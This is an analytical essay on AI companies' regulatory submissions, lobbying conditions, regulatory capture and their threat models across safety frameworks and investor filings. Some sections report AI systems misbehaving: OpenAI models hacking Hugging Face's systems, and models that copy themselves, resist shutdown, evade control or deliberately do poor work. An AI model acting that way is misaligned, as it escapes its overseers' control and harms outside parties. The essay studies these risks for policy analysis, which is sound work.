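The job loss row is nearly empty, only partly because of what governments asked. The request for comments on the AI Action Plan was open-ended, and members of the public raised jobs without being asked. Carvão and colleagues describe 463 submissions from outside the technology industry that contained few detailed proposals but strongly opposed the direction of AI, citing lost jobs, unpaid use of creative work and environmental damage. When technology companies discussed work, they mostly discussed the need for training. PepsiCo came closer to conceding the hazard, warning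 that some employers might see automation as an immediate solution and asking for responsible deployment.

### Six conditions that narrow a concession

Two companies at step 4 can want very different laws, depending on the conditions they attach.

The most common condition is a size or cost threshold, which limits a duty to models that took at least a certain amount of computing or money to train. A threshold is sound when compliance is expensive, the danger comes mainly from the largest models, and an agency can adjust the figure as training gets cheaper. If the figure is fixed, the rule will miss more of the models it was meant to cover over time. California took that risk when it left changes to SB 53's coverage to the legislature.

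Companies can also try to move a threshold or avoid it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, cite a researcher at a European think tank who described industry attempts to raise the EU's computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, point to research on how developers could get around such thresholds with federated learning, which spreads training across separate machines or organizations.

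An exemption for open-source models works like a threshold based on how a company releases a model. Google asked the EU for one in 2021, and the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. The exemption makes sense for volunteers who publish code and earn nothing from it, but it would defeat the purpose of a rule about weapons, because a developer could escape the rule by giving a dangerous model to everyone. The EU's exemption for open-source AI systems excludes high-risk uses, banned practices and systems with disclosure duties. Yew and Judge warn that companies use the term "open-source" loosely, so a law that doesn't define it lets them classify themselves.

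The second condition shifts the duty to another party. This is sound when that party can do the work and must do it by law, but it makes the rule ineffective when the duty falls on a deployer that can't fix the model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to examine laws that ignore this limit. In its game, a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose model, and specialist companies adapt it for particular uses. A weak standard that binds only the specialists can reduce safety, plausibly because the developer does less when it knows others must make up the difference. Suitable standards for both parties raise safety and performance above their unregulated levels. The result is theoretical, so it shows that shifting the duty can backfire but not how often it does.

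CalChamber (2024) wanted SB 1047 to shift liability to the malicious user. If the user's liability replaces the developer's, nobody has a duty to prevent the attack.

The third condition is a comparison baseline. SB 53's baseline is sound because it keeps the rule from restricting information that anyone can find in a library. But a baseline that includes other AI models, as in NTIA's 2024 test, changes with every release and can leave the rule with nothing to restrict.

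Companies also ask for more evidence before any law is passed. Waiting is reasonable if someone has a deadline for collecting the evidence and any harm in the meantime can be reversed. Without a deadline, waiting keeps the law from having any effect, especially when the same companies control the models that researchers would need to test.

Yew and Judge examine a version of this request in which companies call the science of AI testing "nascent." OpenAI used the word in its 2023 comment to NTIA, and Anthropic, writing about SB 1047, cited this nascency as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Yew and Judge see a feedback loop. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough for voluntary policies, which call for certain safeguards when a model reaches a certain capability, but too immature for a law. They also ask for more research, which then makes the voluntary policies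 look more scientific.

This criticism is strong against a company that opposes every binding duty. It is weaker against Anthropic, because a test can be good enough to justify caution but too unreliable to prove that a company broke the law. Anthropic also stopped waiting for the science to improve in 2026, when it proposed compulsory outside evaluation.

The fifth condition is that regulation come from another level of government. This is reasonable when that government is acting, or when many versions of one rule would add paperwork without adding safety. In its comment on the AI Action Plan, the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm, argued that a patchwork of state laws is especially hard on startups with limited resources. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out in the same docket that state legislatures had begun to address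 fairness.

A company's preference for which government should regulate it leaves a rule without substance if the company names no duty it would accept from that government. Anthropic's 2026 proposal avoids this problem by making preemption of state laws depend on a strong federal law.

Finally, some companies describe regulation as the larger danger. SIIA and CTA (2024), two trade associations, argued that SB 1047 would restrict the development of safety tools and testing, and would send users to less safe foreign models. Rules can do harm, and officials can investigate claims like these. The argument is much weaker when a company describes only a rule's drawbacks and never estimates the danger the rule addresses, because every rule has drawbacks and the same reasoning would defeat all of them.

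Several responses on the AI Action Plan were of this weaker kind. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* quotes Google's view that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. The investor True Ventures called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups." Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticizes the national version of the argument, the belief that a country becomes more secure by removing safety oversight in order to dominate AI. Abiri accepts that AI creates national security problems but argues for stronger rules to address them.

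### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is one explanation for the pattern in the table. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, lobbying that fails or that improves a rule does not count as capture.

In the classic account, established companies seek strict rules that keep new competitors out. More recent accounts also cover companies that weaken or prevent rules. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, asking which of the two was the greater concern in American AI policy. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, but contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

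Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them, an economist, said that worrying about legal barriers to entry made no sense when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain the economics behind that view in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. Training a leading model is very expensive and serving each additional customer is cheap, so the market tends toward a few large firms even without legal barriers. They warn that concentration could increase regulatory capture, but add that a dominant firm might invest more in safety because it faces less pressure to rush.

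The filings also fit poorly with the classic account, in which companies seek regulation to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. The main exception in the table is the licensing proposals that OpenAI and Microsoft made in 2023. In 2024 most large developers opposed SB 1047, and the 2026 proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic would exempt small developers from the frontier duties.

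The account in which companies weaken rules fits the cases better. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts the industry's support for government testing led by industry experts with its fierce opposition to SB 1047, which covered very few models. Legislators later removed audits from SB 53 and cut most of its maximum fine, and the drafters of the EU code took discrimination off the compulsory list.

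Some evidence doesn't fit the view that companies are steering AI policy toward weaker regulation. The EU placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI after three years of lobbying against those duties, and it kept a computing threshold that Google and Meta had criticized. The British government dropped the copyright exception that AI companies wanted. Anthropic asked for a government power to block its own models, which is hard to explain as an attempt to weaken regulation. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

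Capture is also hard to prove because people disagree about what the public interest requires. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, innovation and legal certainty. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats capture as a reason to legislate less, arguing that rules written in haste tend to reflect the preferences of large companies. If both a strict law and the absence of a law can count as capture, calling either one capture isn't useful until someone has shown which was worse for the public.

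*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sets out 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 cases of them in 100 news articles about four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Claims that regulation stifles innovation, the same argument as the sixth narrowing condition, were among the most common. The count measures how often such tactics appeared in the news coverage, not how often they changed a law.

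### Whether companies flood regulators with information

Well-resourced companies might also capture regulators by submitting so much technical material that officials can't check it all and come to depend on the companies to interpret it. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in American comments on AI.

The researchers searched the Federal Register for AI-related terms and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets, from 10 agencies, that focused strongly on AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets contained 13,698 comments, and 2,664 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, mass-campaign letters and comments shorter than two pages. Individuals had written most of the short comments, so the members of the public who remain in the study are unusually thorough.

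Commenters cite sources in hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. Tran and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each format and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract every citation and the sentence that used it. They checked its results against 101 comments they had marked by hand. About 82 percent of the citing sentences it extracted were correct, and it found about 90 percent of those they had marked. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, using fixed rules, a second AI model and manual checks.

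Longer comments usually contain more citations, so the researchers used regression to compare comments of equal length. They also accounted for differences among dockets and for organizations that commented more than once. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table shows how other groups compared.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length |
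|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organizations | 2.32 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 |
| Businesses | 1.00 |
| Individuals | 0.62 |

The differences among the top four groups are not statistically significant, but all four cited significantly more than businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. In business comments, the expected number of research articles cited was 83 percent lower than the number of websites.

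About 56 percent of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis cited their own organization's work at least once, so businesses were not unusual in doing so. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters: 13 civil society organizations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Preprints, which are papers that haven't yet passed peer review, made up 42 percent of all research citations, and no group relied on them significantly more than the others. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to preprints, though that figure is based on only 117 citations. The share for universities was 38.5 percent.

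Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can use comments alone to capture regulators through information. Their evidence is good on volume, because a company trying to overwhelm an agency with sources would cite more of them than a university does. Wei and colleagues found much the same. Information overload came up in only one of their interviews, where the example was the many industry comments on NIST's voluntary risk framework.

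Companies can also control information by withholding it. Experts in nine of the 17 interviews described this, giving examples such as OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Short source lists are consistent with that account. An agency can't judge a company's claim that its model is safe if the company describes neither the tests nor the results.

A citation count can't settle the matter because it doesn't measure the value of the evidence. A company's link to its own 100-page safety report counts as one website citation, and an unpublished experiment described in the comment doesn't count. The business category also includes many firms that don't develop AI. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine why commenters cited each source or how regulators used it.

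Their description of commenters' roles goes beyond what these data support. They call civil society groups "honest brokers," who widen the range of options, because the groups cite many kinds of sources. They call businesses "issue advocates," who narrow that range. But they didn't record which policies the comments supported, and a campaign group can cite 50 sources that all favor one policy.

Public comments are also only one way companies try to influence AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Leach (2026) found in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that participants in the 2023 and 2024 Senate hearings on AI oversight overwhelmingly represented the technology industry; companies that can explain AI to senators in person have less need to submit detailed written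 comments.

### Sincere uncertainty

Companies may also have been unsure how dangerous their models were and changed their positions as they learned more. Some entries in the table fit this explanation well. Google said in 2023 that nobody had identified a specific risk from general-purpose AI, but by 2026 it accepted rules on weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI asked for mandatory monitoring for misalignment after its own models had hacked outside systems.

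OpenAI's earlier shift is hard to explain as a response to the level of danger. Between 2023 and early 2025, its models became much more capable, yet it went from supporting licenses to asking for a purely voluntary program. New evidence that the danger was smaller could explain the change, but OpenAI offered none in its 2025 filing, and a few months later it treated one of its products as high-risk for biological and chemical weapons.

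Companies also applied different standards of proof to different hazards. In their comments on the EU code, they said discrimination was too hard to measure in a model alone, but they did not object to mandatory assessment of loss of control, which is at least as hard to measure. If their doubts about measurement were sincere, they should have raised them for both hazards.

Uncertainty can't explain the choice between acting and waiting either. Anthropic and NetChoice both said in 2024 that no AI-enabled catastrophe had happened, yet Anthropic concluded that developers should take precautions and be held responsible for failures, while NetChoice concluded that the governor should veto the bill. They disagreed because they weighed a possible disaster against the drawbacks of a law differently.

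The findings on citations also fit this explanation poorly. Tran and colleagues point out that companies call for evidence-based policy while supplying less evidence than most other organizations, and suggest that these calls may be a way to delay regulation. A more charitable reading is that many businesses treat a comment as a statement of their position and leave the research to others. But a company that wants regulators to wait for evidence before making a rule has a particular reason to share what it knows.

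### Commercial position

The third explanation is that companies support rules that suit their products. The AI Action Plan responses quoted by Carvão and colleagues are a simple test of this, because the White House let respondents choose their own priorities.

| Respondent | Main business | What it asked for or promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Chips | Security features built into hardware |
| Amazon | Cloud services, among others | More AI infrastructure for classified government work |
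| Snowflake | Data platforms | At least 50 important datasets for AI developers |
| Meta | Open-weight models, at the time | Open models in government purchasing; no export controls on weights |
| IBM | Business software and open models | Separate duties for developers and deployers; voluntary impact assessments |
| True Ventures | Investment in startups | A law limiting liability |

The close match doesn't prove that the companies are insincere. A chipmaker knows more about hardware security than about most other remedies, and people who believe in open models are likely to build them.

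Commercial position explains the narrowing conditions better than the steps. Developers of open-weight models used comparison baselines and warned about foreign competitors, since a duty to control a model after release would threaten their whole approach. Investors objected to thresholds that might cover startups. Suppliers of general-purpose software wanted the duties to fall on their customers. Closed developers could more easily accept testing before release because they already controlled access to their models.

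Whether a company releases open weights or sells closed access is a poor predictor of whether it will accept a binding duty at all. OpenAI and Google both sold access to closed models in 2023, but OpenAI supported licensing and Google opposed a new regulator. Meta released open weights throughout 2023 and 2024, but it told the House of Lords that it accepted regulatory checks, then opposed hard law four months later. Mistral also releases open weights, and it signed the EU code, but Meta did not.

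Some companies also conceded points that could hurt their own business. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, proposed licenses for the operators of large AI computing centers. Hugging Face, which depends on open models, named fake intimate images made with such models as the most pressing danger.

These positions could also have commercial motives. Microsoft could afford a license better than a smaller cloud company could, and Hugging Face may have hoped to draw attention away from rules on large models. But an explanation that can be made to fit every position after the fact has little predictive value. A better test would be to predict each company's positions from its business before reading its next submission, then count how often the predictions are right.

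## What the submissions reveal about the companies' own threat models

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and how severe the harm could be. "Biological weapons" names only a hazard, whereas a threat model might describe a person with some laboratory training who uses a chatbot to fix failed attempts at growing a known pathogen, then releases it and kills thousands of people. Regulators need this detail to choose a remedy. Filters on the chatbot might stop that person, but a hostile government could avoid them by stealing the model's weights.

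Most submissions leave out at least one part of a threat model, such as who would cause the harm, how they would do it, or how bad it would be. When Microsoft told NTIA in 2024 that CBRN weapons might justify licenses, it stressed how bad the harm could be and said little about who would cause it or how. Meta's phishing example included an attacker and a method but no estimate of the damage. Anthropic's 2023 comment on audits came closest to a complete threat model for loss of control, because it described a model that uploads itself to the internet and earns money.

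Companies have some good reasons to omit details from their submissions. Describing the exact steps to making a weapon could help an attacker, and a letter about a bill has little room for them. But companies also write about dangers in safety policies, investor documents and other reports, so readers can check whether the submissions match those accounts.

### OpenAI's safety framework

A safety framework is a company's published policy for deciding when a model needs extra protection before the company develops it further or releases it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, contains much fuller threat models than the company's submissions do. For biological and chemical weapons, it describes a "novice" with basic relevant technical training who gets more help from the model in making a known weapon than the tools of 2021 could provide. The harm must be severe, which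 OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In its comment to the White House a month before the framework, OpenAI mentioned weapons once and did not mention loss of control. The framework made AI self-improvement one of three "tracked" dangers, along with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In it, OpenAI warned that faster AI research could outpace its oversight and create "risks to maintaining human control of the AI system itself." OpenAI was almost certainly already working on this policy when it sent the comment, so leaving out loss of control was a choice about what to tell the administration and is poor evidence of what OpenAI thought its models might do.

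The revision also changed which dangers OpenAI tracked:

- **Persuasion** left the framework. OpenAI said it did not fit the new definition of severe harm and needed solutions at the level of society.
- **Nuclear and radiological weapons** became a research category, because OpenAI could not fully study nuclear weapons without classified information.
- **Model autonomy** split up. Self-improvement stayed on the tracked list, while a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown became a research category.

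OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. According to Fortune (2025), some experts praised the clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. A model that did as much for each OpenAI researcher as a capable mid-career engineer would require only stronger security under the self-improvement category. OpenAI listed a misalignment report as a potential response if such a model could also carry out long attacks without direction.

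The framework also handles moving baselines better than OpenAI's 2024 comment on open weights. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with weapons to what the tools of 2021 offered, so no new model raises the baseline for the next. But OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. These are real limits, although OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

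### A second framework written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach, but the two documents cover different sets of dangers.

| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
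| Deaths or injuries that count as severe | Thousands killed or gravely injured | More than 50 killed in one incident |
| Financial damage that counts as severe | Hundreds of billions of dollars | More than $1 billion |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three risk tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Included, with more research promised |
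| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Models that evade human control | Research categories | Three risk tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Manipulation | Left out | Included, with an "exploratory" approach |

An attack that killed 200 people with a model's help would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's 2026 framework but fall far short of the one in its 2025 framework. The lower 2026 figures resemble those in SB 53, and all four main categories match the EU's compulsory list. The 2026 framework therefore mostly shows what the law required OpenAI to assess.

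Manipulation is the clearest example, because OpenAI had removed it from its own policy a year earlier. OpenAI now calls its approach exploratory because of the subject's "nascency as a systemic risk area." That explanation is hard to accept from a company that had tracked persuasion since 2023. OpenAI argues more convincingly in the same document that monitoring a model after release can catch influence campaigns that testing beforehand would miss.

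Having two frameworks may also affect enforcement. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own safety plan, and OpenAI has designated the newer document as that plan. A promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework* is therefore probably harder to enforce.

### When an incident changed the threat model

In both frameworks, OpenAI had considered that a model could escape its developer's control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that as models grow more capable, developing and testing them inside the company becomes riskier. Here the model causes the harm by exploiting weak security in a research environment, before any customer has access.

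OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would take about 20 percent as much computing as the model use it monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was also revising its *Preparedness Framework*.

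According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded by September that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, when it only suspected that Astra had reached the threshold, OpenAI stopped many Astra workloads but let those that met its new security requirements continue.

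Within weeks, OpenAI asked Congress in its September essay to require monitoring for misalignment. Its policy position on this hazard matched its spending, which makes the concession much more credible than the company's general statements about public safety in 2023.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google also appears to have deliberately left loss of control out of its June 2026 policy paper. In September 2025, Google DeepMind had already extended its Frontier Safety Framework to models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

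The same revision added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The two companies had access to much the same research, so they probably differed more in how they defined severe harm than in what they knew. A company may leave a danger out of its framework just because it doesn't meet the company's criteria for inclusion.

Meta's framework was closer to its submissions. The version published in February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but left out loss of control, consistent with the skepticism about superintelligence that the company had expressed to the House of Lords. OpenAI credited Meta's framework with helping to shape OpenAI's own five criteria for choosing which dangers to track, which require the harm to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

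Those criteria help explain why discrimination rarely appears in such frameworks. A biased hiring model can harm many people, but this kind of harm is not new, it accumulates slowly, and its victims can still seek compensation. A company can apply the criteria honestly and still exclude most of the harms that its customers' users are likely to face.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must describe risks to their business in an annual report called a 10-K. According to *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study of these reports by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies were increasingly disclosing AI risks and mainly discussed legal and competitive ones.

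A 10-K warns shareholders about financial losses, so its focus on lawsuits and competitors is unsurprising. If a bank's software rejects loan applicants because of their race, the bank's 10-K may describe the harm as a fine or a damaged reputation. The applicants' losses are relevant there only if the bank ends up paying for them. A public comment is supposed to address the public's losses, so it can describe the same hazard as a harm to the applicants.

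Shareholders may sue a company over a risk it failed to disclose, which encourages its lawyers to list everything in disclosures to investors. In a public comment, the lawyers have reason to keep admissions short.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The filing's risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the one Meta filed before its own stock market debut, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Readers can infer little about how likely the company considers a risk from its inclusion in a list that long.

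### What 200 large companies acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues, who mostly work at MIT, looked beyond securities filings. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including sustainability reports, AI policies and an annual report from every company.

The researchers searched these documents for 165 terms and had a language model compare the matching passages with a list of 24 AI risks. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. A general mention of "privacy concerns" did not count unless the company linked it to AI. People checked the result for every company and risk. When judging whether a passage acknowledged any risk, the model agreed with human coders more often than the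 coders agreed with each other, which suggests that the model did well and that the judgment is hard.

Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged no AI risk, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 70 percent. Among the largest 100, the figure was 32 percent. The table shows some of the individual risks.

| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
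|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0.0% |

There was no correlation between how many companies acknowledged a risk and how severe 272 AI risk experts considered it. Companies acknowledged a risk more often if the experts considered their sector more vulnerable to it, but not if the experts held them more responsible for addressing it.

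The sample included 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the largest 100 companies, such as Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of them (85 percent) acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two (15 percent) acknowledged misalignment. This is almost the reverse of what companies told the White House in 2025, when industry respondents rarely mentioned discrimination. Many of these firms evidently knew about the hazard and discussed it in documents for customers and investors. Its absence from their comments is therefore better evidence of what they thought the administration wanted to hear than of which risks they recognized.

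The misalignment figure needs more caution. With only 13 developers, one more acknowledgement would have raised it to 23 percent. Saeri and colleagues excluded model cards, the reports that accompany individual models, in which developers often describe tests for deception. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because neither was listed on a stock exchange. Both had written about misalignment more than most developers, so the study probably understates how often leading developers acknowledge it.

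None of the largest 100 companies, including Meta, acknowledged concentration of power as a risk. The researchers collected most of their documents in January and February 2026. In August, Mark Zuckerberg called concentrated control of AI the main danger. He may have changed his mind or held the view for years, but Meta had apparently not considered it worth including in the documents the researchers examined.

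### Anthropic across the records

The MIT study does not include Anthropic, but the company has made submissions, published a safety framework and filed with the securities regulator, so its statements on loss of control are easy to compare across these documents.

| Record | What Anthropic wrote about losing control of a model | Fit with its June 2026 policy proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on audits, 2023 | Proposed tests for a model that copies itself and earns money | Same hazard, with conditions on mandatory testing |
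| Risk report, August 2026 | Set out specific pathways and judged severe hidden misalignment very unlikely | Same hazard, with a reassuring estimate for current models |
| S-1, October 2026 | Warned of existential risk | Same severity, with a more ordinary account of misalignment |
| Chief executive's essay, November 2026 | Said the risk depends on training, inspection and willingness to hold a model back | Agrees |

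Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to a complete threat model. It separates misalignment that Anthropic knows about from misalignment it has missed, and considers a model that deliberately does poor work across many tasks. Anthropic also judges that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use.

That judgment fits poorly with the strongest power in Anthropic's policy proposal, which would let the government block a model's release. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. The proposal's independent evaluations and whistleblower protections could help during that period, but a regulator that intervened only at release would miss the more likely route to catastrophe.

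Anthropic's promises have also changed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The version Anthropic (2026) announced in February relies more on safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. By July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

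The research organization GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that it still relied largely on self-reporting. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that a company does better to admit constraints than to leave in place promises it won't keep, though other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. While revising its promises, Anthropic was asking for stricter laws, which is consistent with a belief that one developer would lose too much by slowing down alone. The revision doesn't show that Anthropic considered the danger smaller.

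The S-1 is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's other statements. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, concludes that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and downplayed the danger "quite a lot." He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own development. In June, Anthropic had told policymakers that automated AI research could make other catastrophic risks worse. Both statements can be true, since a company may need a technology commercially and still consider it dangerous, but Anthropic mainly emphasized the need to investors and the danger to policymakers.

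In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published a month after the S-1, Amodei (2026) again named cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as risks that developers could reduce. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is modest, but it lost Anthropic time in a competitive market, which none of the company's written concessions had done.

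### Belief, legal caution and the policy team's brief

A submission can reflect what a company's leaders believe, what its lawyers consider safe to admit or what its policy team hopes to achieve. The wording alone rarely shows which, but comparing it with what the company says elsewhere helps. If a company describes the same danger to regulators, investors and its own engineers, the simplest explanation is that its leaders believe the danger is real. If it mentions the danger only where a law requires it to, as OpenAI does with manipulation in its second framework, legal duty is a better explanation. OpenAI's March 2025 comment and Google's 2026 policy paper don't mention loss of control, which looks more like a choice by their policy teams.

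Spending money or giving up time to address a danger is better evidence that a company believes in it than writing about it, though the motive can still be mixed. OpenAI's pause in August followed an embarrassing breach that exposed it to investigations and lawsuits, so a company with no fear of catastrophe might have paused too.

Companies' conduct can also fall short of their statements. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 companies' public documents against their promises to the Biden administration. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent. The scores reflect only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A low score therefore shows that outsiders cannot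 confirm that a company kept its promise, just as they cannot confirm from a filing what it believes.

Employees may also disagree with their companies' submissions. In July 2026, about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already called for mandatory rules, so their employees who signed were not necessarily contradicting them. The contrast was sharper at Meta, where Zuckerberg rejected pre-release government review in August.

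The letter doesn't show what most employees thought. People who wanted regulation chose to sign it, and Google and Meta each employ many times more people than signed it. Others may have agreed but didn't sign because they feared for their jobs.

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned before the company's S-1 became public, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives." A colleague put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at more than 10 percent. That estimate is much more specific than anything in Anthropic's submissions, which described possible catastrophes without saying how likely they were. It doesn't directly contradict the company's reassuring risk report, which assessed particular models and not the whole future of AI. A confidential survey of a developer's research staff would give regulators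 a better idea of the range of views among them than a petition or a resignation would.
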